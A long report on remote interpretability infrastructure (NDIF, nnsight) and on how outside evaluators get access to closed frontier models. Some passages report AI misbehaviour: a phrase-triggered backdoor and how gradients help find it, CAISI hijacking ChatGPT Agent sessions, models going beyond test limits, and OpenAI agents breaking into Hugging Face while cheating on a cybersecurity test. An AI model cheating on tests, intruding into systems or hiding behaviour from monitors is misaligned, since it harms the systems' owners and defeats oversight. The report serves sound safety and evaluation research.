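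The server received few requests in mid-May but more than 700 on its busiest day in late June. Heithoff and colleagues take the increase as a sign that participants had become comfortable with the system. But the number of requests doesn't reliably show how many users were active. A single script that patches each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers for 60 pairs of sentences, one patch per request, sends 720 requests.

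Most requests succeeded even in the busiest week, but models sometimes froze, runs stopped partway, and errors appeared under heavy load. Downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. Participants asked for automatic retries after a lost connection, compressed results, and a way to run several steps as one task, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. They also wanted built-in support for training sparse autoencoders remotely. Heithoff and colleagues consider the error rate acceptable for a pilot at a small institution, but they don't say what rate would be too high.

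### How far to trust the ratings

Participants rated the pilot 4.2 out of 5 on average for how easy it was to start and use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half estimated that it had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. All the participants wanted to keep using it.

Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few participants gave feedback. They don't say how many, but their percentages suggest six. If half the respondents, a third of them and one more person make up the whole group, that one person is a sixth of it. The 83.3% who had partly integrated the platform into their research would then be five people out of six, and 25 points divided by six gives the reported average of about 4.2. If so, ten of the 16 participants didn't answer, and the third who saved 30–50% of their time were two people.

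People who gave up on the platform were probably less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and the team had selected applicants partly for their motivation to use it. The time savings are the participants' own estimates, and no comparison group did the same work by other means. It is also unclear what each participant compared the platform with. Judging by NDIF's benchmark, the small models that participants mostly used would have run faster on a suitable local GPU, so any savings probably came from not having to find and set one up.

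The pilot is reasonable evidence that a small team can install NDIF's software, run it for six weeks and attract researchers who complete experiments with it, but very weak evidence about how much time those researchers saved.

### After the pilot

According to the 2025 paper, the participating institutions had agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected pilot users after the project ended. The team's other plans were not yet settled. It was negotiating with Heilbronn University for access to a cluster of Nvidia H200 GPUs, had applied for a grant to build tools that need little or no code, and planned to test AMD GPUs. For a larger service, it was considering reserved time slots and a quota of GPU time for each user.

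Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the software on a supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University (FAU) in Germany, using eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each. Most of the code worked on AMD hardware after minor changes, but the supercomputer's rules caused more trouble. NDIF's software uses Docker, a system for packaging programs. FAU didn't allow Docker on the supercomputer because it can give users administrator rights, so the team had to repackage the main parts for another system and rewrite many of the scripts. The supercomputer also stopped every job after a fixed time, but a shared model has to stay loaded between requests. Universities that want to run such a platform on an existing supercomputer would therefore need a special arrangement for it.

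### NDIF's capacity in 2026

NDIF also runs on a supercomputer, Delta, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. According to NDIF's front page as of June 2026, *Cracking open AI's black box*, it uses one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40 GPUs each, or 32 GPUs in total. NCSA lists eight such H200 nodes and 100 such A40 nodes, so NDIF uses an eighth of the H200 nodes and 6% of the A40 nodes.

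The page shows four models. It labels Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion weights) "warm". It doesn't define these labels, but "hot" probably means already loaded on GPUs and "warm" means ready to load.

Unless NDIF splits a model across nodes or compresses it further, it can keep only one of its two largest models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, on GPUs at a time. The H200 node's eight GPUs have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB together. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, which leaves too little room for DeepSeek R1 even at one byte per weight. An A40 node has only 192 GB, enough for Llama 3.1 70B but not for either of the larger models. NDIF could keep the other model in the H200 node's ordinary memory, which is 2 TB according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*.

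Someone who wants to use Llama 3.1 405B may therefore have to wait for it to load, the delay a shared platform is meant to remove. Loading would take about four minutes at the speed in NDIF's 2024 benchmark. Reserving a whole H200 node on Delta usually takes much longer. ACCESS, the US programme that allocates time on publicly funded research computers, reports an average wait of 4.8 hours over 30 days and a longest wait of 74.3 hours on its *delta gpu* page. The researcher then has the node to themselves for at most 48 hours.

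A status page lists the models NDIF currently hosts, and users can request others. NDIF's front page and FAQ don't explain who gets priority when two groups want different large models at the same time.

NDIF lists a small staff of three software engineers and an outreach manager, alongside the five professors who lead the project. Users can ask questions on a Discord server with more than 1,200 members, report bugs on GitHub and attend workshops.

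NDIF's current hardware may become unavailable before its grant ends. Its NSF award runs until 30 April 2028, but in December 2025 ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail* listed Delta's GPUs as in production only until 31 August 2027. For the final eight months of the award, NDIF would need either an extension of Delta's service or another machine. It has changed machines before, when it moved from DeltaAI to Delta.

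### Who may use it, and on what terms

According to its FAQ, NDIF admits researchers who are based in the US or have a US collaborator. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, a guide for users of the probing tool, is too strict in saying that NDIF admits only "US-based users". Users create an account through a service that accepts university logins. NDIF's registration page describes all its models as open for public use, but this seems to refer to the models, not to who can get an account.

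The lmprobe guide may have confused NDIF's rule with the rules for Delta. Since September 2025, ACCESS has required the lead researcher on a project to belong to a US institution and all users to register with an institutional email address (*Important update*, 2025). Those rules apply to people who request their own time on machines such as Delta, and the announcement doesn't mention NDIF.

According to Granted AI's *NSF National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for LLM Transparency Research*, a listing on a commercial grants website, users must also accept a service agreement and submit a short statement of what they intend to do. This is plausible, but the listing is second-hand, and Granted AI advises readers to check the official page.

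NDIF's FAQ and registration page list no quotas, maximum run times, uptime guarantees or past outages. Use may still be limited, so a researcher planning a job of several hours should ask first.

The operators of other academic services are more explicit about how little they guarantee. NHR@FAU's *Request LLM API key & documentation* sets out the terms of a separate language-model service at FAU, eDIF's partner. The operators may stop the service without notice, replace models at any time and limit the number of requests. Supercomputer maintenance may also interrupt the service. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026) reports similar conditions at Dutch institutions, where unreliable GPUs, limited cooling and scheduled shutdowns affect what users can run and when. SURF, the Dutch universities' shared computing organisation, is testing a service in which models can be active or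 asleep, much like NDIF's hot and warm models. NDIF probably has similar interruptions, since it also depends on a supercomputer that needs maintenance.

### Debugging at a distance

When an experiment fails on a researcher's own machine, they can pause the program, inspect its variables and try again. A remote experiment usually runs on the server from start to finish, so the researcher has to work from the error message and any printed output. nnsight makes these messages harder to interpret because it takes the code out of the tracing block and compiles it separately, so without correction the line numbers could point to the wrong place in the researcher's file. NDIF's developer guide has sections on reconstructing errors and line numbers.

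In January 2026, NDIF prepared version 0.5.16 of the library, which made several of these problems easier to deal with. Error messages now show the relevant lines of the researcher's code, and a live display shows each request's status and how long it has been running. The server can also send part of an experiment back to the researcher's computer during a run, so the researcher can examine a value there before the experiment ends.

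A common cause of remote failures is that researchers keep helper functions in a separate file, which the server doesn't have. A script that works locally then stops with a "module not found" error when run remotely. Another new function lets researchers register the file so that nnsight sends its contents with the request.

Some mistakes produce no useful error. *Batch Dimension Inconsistency Between Local and Remote Execution* describes one that David Bau found in version 0.5.13. He ran the same code on Llama-3.1-8B locally and on NDIF, with one two-token prompt. The local run returned an array of shape 1 × 2 × 4,096, for one prompt, two tokens and 4,096 numbers per token. The remote run returned 2 × 4,096, without the first dimension. Code that expected three dimensions could therefore work on the researcher's machine but fail on the server with a cryptic error. This version did not provide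 the "seamless transition" between local and remote runs that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues promise on their project page.

Bau attributes the difference to how remote execution handles the data, but the two machines may instead have had different versions of the library that defines the Llama model. His code used `output[0]`, which selects only the first sentence in versions where the layer returns its activations directly. With a single sentence, this would produce the shapes he saw. A test with two sentences would distinguish the explanations, because `output[0]` would drop the second sentence if the versions were the cause, while a formatting fault would leave it in. If the versions were the cause, a researcher who sent 32 sentences might get results for only one.

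When a remote request fails, researchers can also misjudge the cause. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits a study that tested models through an online service and reported that two families of models, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. The audit withdrew this finding because the failures could have come from the models, the provider, a time limit or the study's own software, and because five runs with one of the families had succeeded. Some of these models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the study's software may have stopped waiting too early.

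### Library versions

Researchers can't choose which library versions a shared server runs, whereas they can keep old versions on their own machines. Before version 0.5.16, nnsight sent functions to NDIF as bytecode, a compiled form of Python that changes between versions, so researchers needed a Python version compatible with the server's. The library now sends source code, so a computer running Python 3.10 can work with a server running Python 3.11.

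Other libraries can still cause trouble if their versions differ between the researcher's computer and the server. The same update added a function called `compare()`, which lists the package versions on both machines and highlights differences in the most important packages, which are nnsight, PyTorch and transformers (the library that defines most of the models). A researcher could use it to check for a mismatch like the one that may have caused Bau's problem.

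nnsight itself also changes quickly. It went from version 0.5 in mid-2025 to 0.8.4, and the newer design requires users to write some operations in a different order. A script published with a paper in 2024 may therefore need rewriting before it runs on NDIF again. Researchers can make this easier by saving the output of `compare()` with their results, so that others know which versions produced them.

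### Repeating a study after a model has gone

The audit of online models also shows how quickly a hosted study can become impossible to repeat. Its main comparison covered eight models, and the provider withdrew four of them on 15 July 2026, a month after the measurements. Ten of the 15 models in the original plan were gone. One of the missing models had ranked second, and neither the researchers nor a reviewer could query it again through that service. The audit recommends that researchers date every measurement, keep the raw output of each run and present any ranking as valid only for its date.

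NDIF's users are in a better position, because the weights of its models are public. If NDIF stopped offering a model, another researcher with the right hardware could still download it and repeat the work. That hardware is easy to get for an 8-billion-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B would need at least eleven 80 GB GPUs at two bytes per weight, so only a few laboratories could check the result. Storing the weights at lower precision would reduce the number of GPUs needed, and the Ansbach team has proposed studying how much this affects interpretability results.

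Keeping the raw output is easy when an experiment returns a few scores per prompt, but not when it returns every activation. For probes, lmprobe keeps local copies as a compromise. A researcher can use them to repeat the analysis without the server, but testing a new prompt or changing a different layer still requires the model.

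## Access to closed frontier models: proposals and practice

Outsiders cannot download Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT, so their research on these models depends on what the developers allow. Since 2022, researchers have proposed ways to give outsiders more access than a chat window provides while developers keep the weights. Developers have also let more outside evaluators test models before release, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave one group office space and company hardware. Very little of this access has included activations or gradients.

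### From structured access to a research API

The term "structured access" comes from a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes his definition, in which a developer constructs "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", partly through software and often through bureaucratic rules. The control is meant to stop people from using the system harmfully, on purpose or by accident, and from escaping the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. An open-weight model can't meet the second aim, because anyone with a copy can change it.

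The definition leaves open how much users should be able to do. An interface that returns only text fits it, and so would one that returned every activation. Bucknall and Trager looked for the least access that would let outsiders do useful safety research, which they call "minimally sufficient access". They sorted the ways researchers interact with a language model into five kinds, checked how often published safety papers had relied on each, and interviewed AI researchers about the access that mattered most to their work. The five kinds are:

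- Sampling: sending prompts automatically, seeing the scores behind each output token, and choosing how the model picks a token from those scores.
- Fine-tuning: training the model further, on examples, with rewards, or with a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) of the researcher's own.
- Inspecting: reading weights, activations, attention patterns and gradients, and running calculations on them.
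- Modifying: changing weights or activations, and inserting calculations in the middle of a run.
- Background material: training data, snapshots from training, families of related models, and details of the architecture.

For open models, nnsight already provides most of the capabilities in the inspecting and modifying categories. Its tracing block is close to what Bucknall and Trager call "custom function insertion".

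They found that limited access had changed what people studied. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviours that only the most capable models show. Others could observe a behaviour but not explain it, because they knew too little about the model's architecture or training. Evaluators were less restricted, since evaluations in 2023 mostly tested behaviour and needed only sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research needed the most access. The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for evaluating models, but disagreed about whether the field would develop them.

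Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted researchers. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. The research APIs would provide more information about each model, as well as access to output scores, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models. The proposed core features do not include access to activations or gradients.

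Under the principle of minimum access, a service designed around the evaluations of 2023 could leave out access to internals, because those evaluations could be run without it. But researchers can't show that such access would improve an evaluation of a closed model until a developer lets them try. A platform like NDIF partly solves this problem, since researchers can develop a method on an open model first and then ask to use it on a closed one.

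### The case against black-box audits

Stephen Casper and 20 co-authors, including Bau of NDIF, took a firmer position in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) summarises much of the argument. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the result depends on how well they choose. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off).

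Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it behave badly only when the prompt contains one particular phrase of eight tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 7 × 10⁴⁰ such phrases, so random prompting would practically never find the right one. An evaluator with gradients can see which changes to the prompt make the bad output more likely and use them to direct the search, although the gradients may offer little guidance if the backdoor is well hidden.

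*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also cites Casper's paper for the point that an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs may misjudge what caused an output. Casper and his co-authors conclude that rigorous audits may need white-box access and information about how the developer designed and trained the model. They don't think auditors need a copy of the weights. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and provide access through an API, or let auditors work on its premises.

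Charnock and colleagues cite several studies of open models where white-box changes to activations or weights exposed harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. They expect the same of closed models, which is reasonable but untested. Casper is one of the 2026 paper's five authors, so the paper isn't an independent endorsement of his earlier argument.

Evaluators themselves accept that behavioural tests have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw many conclusions from results beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). This supports the criticism of black-box testing more than it supports the proposed remedy, because findings about activations may also fail to apply in new settings.

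### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define this concretely. According to Charnock and colleagues, it allows three standards of appropriateness: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They propose an access level for each, covering access to the model, information about it, and time for evaluation.

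**Access Level 1 (AL1)** is an extensive form of black-box access. Before release, evaluators can query the model, snapshots from its training, and a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests. They can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, and read the model's raw reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer. The developer also tells them the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), which hazardous topics the training data included, and how the safeguards work. Evaluators have at least 20 business days for their evaluation.

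Charnock and colleagues see AL1 as the minimum under the Code, suitable for a small update or a model that poses little risk. They partly infer this from the Code's provisions on monitoring after release, under which outsiders should get reasoning traces and versions of the model with few safeguards. They argue that giving the same access before release would cost about as much and be about as risky, so signatories probably have to provide it then too.

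**Access Level 2 (AL2)** adds fine-tuning without content filters, control over sampling, access to the safety filters' responses, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. If a model gives one specific dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only text needs about 10,000 attempts to expect a single case, while one who can get the log-probabilities of that answer can calculate the figure in one pass. The level is meant for models with significantly greater capabilities. Charnock and colleagues consider it "clearly within reach" for developers today, noting that companies have already offered outsiders some fine-tuning and log-probabilities.

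**Access Level 3 (AL3)** is white-box access. Evaluators can read and change activations, use gradients, fine-tune with their own loss function and test the safety filters separately. They receive full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and they have more than 20 business days for their work. This level might suit a model whose capabilities have jumped suddenly, or a case where the release decision depends on the evaluation. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

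The proposal is inconsistent about activations. Its general list of grey-box methods, the category between black-box and white-box, includes reading activations, but its list of what a developer must provide at AL2 omits them. A company could therefore meet AL2 without giving anyone access to activations.

They also argue that one kind of access can't replace another. Even an evaluator who had the whole training set might find a backdoor very hard to detect without white-box access. Extra access is also of little use without enough time to use it. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the Code. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may keep changing the model during testing.

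### What developers stand to lose

Developers' main objection is that more access makes theft easier. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that log-probabilities alone can reveal architectural details, such as the length of a model's internal vectors. Activations and gradients could reveal more, in some cases including weights. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can run evaluators' requests on its own servers, add contracts and activity logs, and close accounts when an evaluation ends. Running requests on the developer's servers prevents users from simply downloading the weights, but it does not by itself stop them from calculating weights from a module's inputs and outputs, as they can on NDIF.

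A malicious evaluator could also misuse their access by asking the helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack, or by leaking prompts that defeat the safety filters. Trade secrets can spread even without theft, because the same few organisations evaluate competing companies and their staff remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues propose limiting each evaluator to the information their task requires.

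Access also takes staff time, because someone at the company has to set up the safeguards, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person for each evaluation, as companies in other industries have.

They conclude that the benefits of more access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weak, because volunteering for a week of black-box testing doesn't show that a company would find more access worthwhile.

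### The RUSI framework

Hurel and colleagues approached the problem from a security perspective in a paper from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. The paper covers only closed models and excludes access by regulators and the police.

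Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks. An attacker might steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, bypass its safety controls, or steal an evaluator's login. Someone might also expose information by accident, or an account might stay active after an evaluation has ended. The researchers match these risks with types of access and propose protections, some for the developer to provide and some for the evaluator.

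Their examples are real incidents but, as they acknowledge, mostly did not involve evaluators. The closest is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good argument against giving outsiders copies of a secret model, but a much weaker one against remote access, which would have given those researchers no file to pass on.

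Hurel and colleagues adopt the AL1, AL2 and AL3 labels from the January paper but define them differently. Raw reasoning traces move up from AL1 to AL2, some activations move down from AL3 to AL2, and AL3 now includes the weights. A company that promised "AL2 access" could therefore be offering activations or not, depending on which definition it used. The taskforce's first recommendation is that the field agree on common terms and levels.

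| Level | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, reasoning traces, early and helpful-only versions | Final outputs and refusals | An API, with special versions of the model for the broader definition |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning | Logits, raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, selected activations | An extended API and a fine-tuning service; for activations, a limited internals service |
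| AL3 | Reading and changing activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning | The same kinds of internals, and reading and changing weights | A platform like NDIF or work on site; no platform can show all the weights and keep them secret |

In the January paper, only AL3 requires something like NDIF. Log-probabilities and fine-tuning don't need such a platform, since log-probabilities come with the output and a developer can run fine-tuning as a separate job. Activation patching and attribution patching do, because the evaluator's operations have to run inside the forward and backward passes. RUSI's AL2 would need a simpler service that returns activations from chosen layers, which would be enough for a linear probe but not for patching.

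A developer could also reach AL3 without building a platform for outsiders, by letting evaluators use its employees' tools in its offices. Anthropic's employees had such a tool, Garçon, in 2021. In autumn 2026, the two companies that had promised the most access chose to bring evaluators into their offices.

### What evaluators received before autumn 2026

Most outside access in 2025 and early 2026 was early black-box access, in which evaluators could test a model before its public release but could study only its outputs. OpenAI says in a post on external testing that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, that it had given outside testers early checkpoints and final release candidates of its o3 model. It said that for these tests it had worked with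 the US and UK government institutes and three private organisations, which were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models; Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models secretly pursue goals of their own; and Pattern Labs.

The government institutes received more access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws. Its staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but they then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself and took control of the session about half the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested safeguards against biological misuse. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI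 gave AISI non-public versions with some protections removed, along with access to the reasoning traces of the models that monitor for misuse. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

These results count against a strong reading of Casper's argument, because both institutes found serious faults without any reported use of activations or gradients. However, they were looking for ways to break a product, and one successful attack is enough to show that a fault exists. To conclude that a model has no backdoor or hidden aim, an evaluator would have to rule out every possibility they had not tested.

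METR's access to models went no deeper than reasoning traces, but it had much broader access to other information. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received unpublished documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026).

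That kind of access can lead to criticism of the developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey whose sample, questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk.

The widest exercise of this period was METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their reasoning traces and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. Each company could decide which of its own evidence METR made public, but none could edit the report. METR says in its *Featured Research* list that it accepts no payment for such work, although companies have given it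 access and free use of their models.

This access depended on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. AISI had worked with the company before, and people familiar with the matter said the decision caused concern in the British government.

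Developers also had new evidence that outside testing can go wrong. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests at two testing partners. OpenAI blamed a combination of the test set-ups, the controls and the models' growing abilities, and noted that such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards. This risk applies to black-box tests in which a model can act on other computers. Letting an evaluator read activations doesn't give the model any new way to act.

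### Anthropic's employee-like access

A more serious incident led the companies to promise more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

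On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to NPR, it includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would show this information to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six members, with roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.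 They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR in the third. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

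According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, so the details could leak. METR already keeps its team separate, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review if the need is great enough.

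Withholding a model's architecture rules out much interpretability work. Someone who patches activations has to know which modules the model has and the shapes of their outputs, and can see the length of any vector they save. An evaluator who isn't allowed to know the architecture could still use a finished tool, such as a probe that returns one score per prompt, but could hardly write new interventions. Reuters' account of METR's access doesn't mention activations or gradients. METR's team may know far more about Anthropic's training and safety practices than any NDIF user knows about Meta's, and still be unable to repeat the Louvre experiment on Claude.

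Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

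### OpenAI's four engagements

OpenAI announced its programme a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff |
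| METR | Look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, some staff |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own analysis software |

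Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with a second assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

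Many safety researchers said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read the Slack messages between OpenAI's staff. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

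OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. Both sides could be right, since a team can see one training run in detail without knowing what is happening elsewhere in the company. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure like what an employee studying similar questions would have.

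OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October has made the arrangement harder to judge. The company fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, and a rule that allows interviews is less useful if employees are afraid to speak.

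### The one engagement about internals

Of the four, only Goodfire's assignment centres on the model's internals. Goodfire sells interpretability software. Its researchers will work at OpenAI and examine the model's internal computations during training, looking for known risks and unusual behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. Their access includes internal signals from the training process, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

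Goodfire's access goes beyond what Charnock and colleagues found in January, when outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether Goodfire can change activations as well as read them, or use gradients. The work also differs from the audits that Casper and colleagues had in mind, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. thezvi writes that it looks a lot like contract work, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

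Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand its own security breaches. According to IT之家, Goodfire preferred to stay independent and sell its technology to several developers. That plan gives it a reason to do good work, but also a reason to avoid embarrassing its customers.

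Goodfire's staff had to go to OpenAI to do this work, and METR's to Anthropic. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API for a wider group, including academics whom no developer would invite to its offices. None of the arrangements announced in autumn 2026 would let a university group send its own experiment to Claude or GPT and get the activations back.

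## What a laboratory with secret weights would have to change

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call it "technically feasible" for a company to adopt their design and keep its parameters secret. They encourage commercial providers to try it, but they don't list the changes it would take. NDIF can't serve as a test, because anyone can download the models it hosts. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (March 2026) reported that, as far as its authors knew, no developer of a closed model provided the model's internal states.

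Laboratories read activations in their own commercial services. *OrigaMI* cites two examples from 2026. Google runs probes that detect misuse inside the public version of Gemini, and Anthropic has tested a series of probes on live traffic, using the ones that need more compute only on suspicious requests. So a developer can keep its weights secret and still read a model's internals when its own engineers choose what to read.

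A laboratory would need a more restricted system if it let outsiders choose their own experiments. Published work proposes some of the restrictions, such as limits on outgoing data. Others, such as hiding the architecture from nnsight's users, are inferences from how the software works.

### Removing access to the weights

NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters. A laboratory with secret weights would have to remove every command that returns a parameter, including `.save()` when called on one. It would also have to keep parameters out of researchers' calculations altogether, because if it blocked only saving the parameters, researchers could still save values calculated from them.

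Most research would lose little, because patching, steering, probes and the logit lens need the model to use its weights but don't need the researcher to see them. Researchers would mainly lose direct study of the weights, such as the comparison Prakash and colleagues made between attention heads and the directions that carried references. For a secret model, the laboratory would have to run that comparison itself and return, for example, one similarity score for each head. Researchers could still make temporary weight edits in the form of additions to a module's output.

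In their table of security risks, Hurel and colleagues rate read access to internals as a high risk for model theft. But this category combines activations, weights and architecture, and the reasons they give are that someone could copy the weights directly or steal the architectural plans. The rating therefore doesn't show how risky it would be to return activations alone.

They rate write access as the most dangerous kind overall, largely because someone could use it to insert a backdoor or remove a safety control for every later user. An activation edit on NDIF can't do this because it disappears when the run ends. A researcher could still steer the model to suppress refusals during their own session, so the laboratory would have to decide who may do that.

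### A map of the model without its architecture

nnsight builds its placeholder model from a configuration file, which for a secret model would reveal the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the arrangement of parts inside each layer. Anthropic withholds this kind of information even from the METR team in its offices.

The laboratory could instead give researchers a simplified map of the model. The standard names in *nnterp* are a possible template, although their purpose is convenience, not secrecy. They give every supported language model the same short tree of token embeddings, numbered layers, a final normalisation step and an output module, with an attention part and a feed-forward part in each layer. For a model with unusual module names, a user writes a short configuration that matches the standard names to the real ones. A laboratory could keep this configuration on its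 server, so a researcher would write `layers_output[20]` without seeing how the layer worked.

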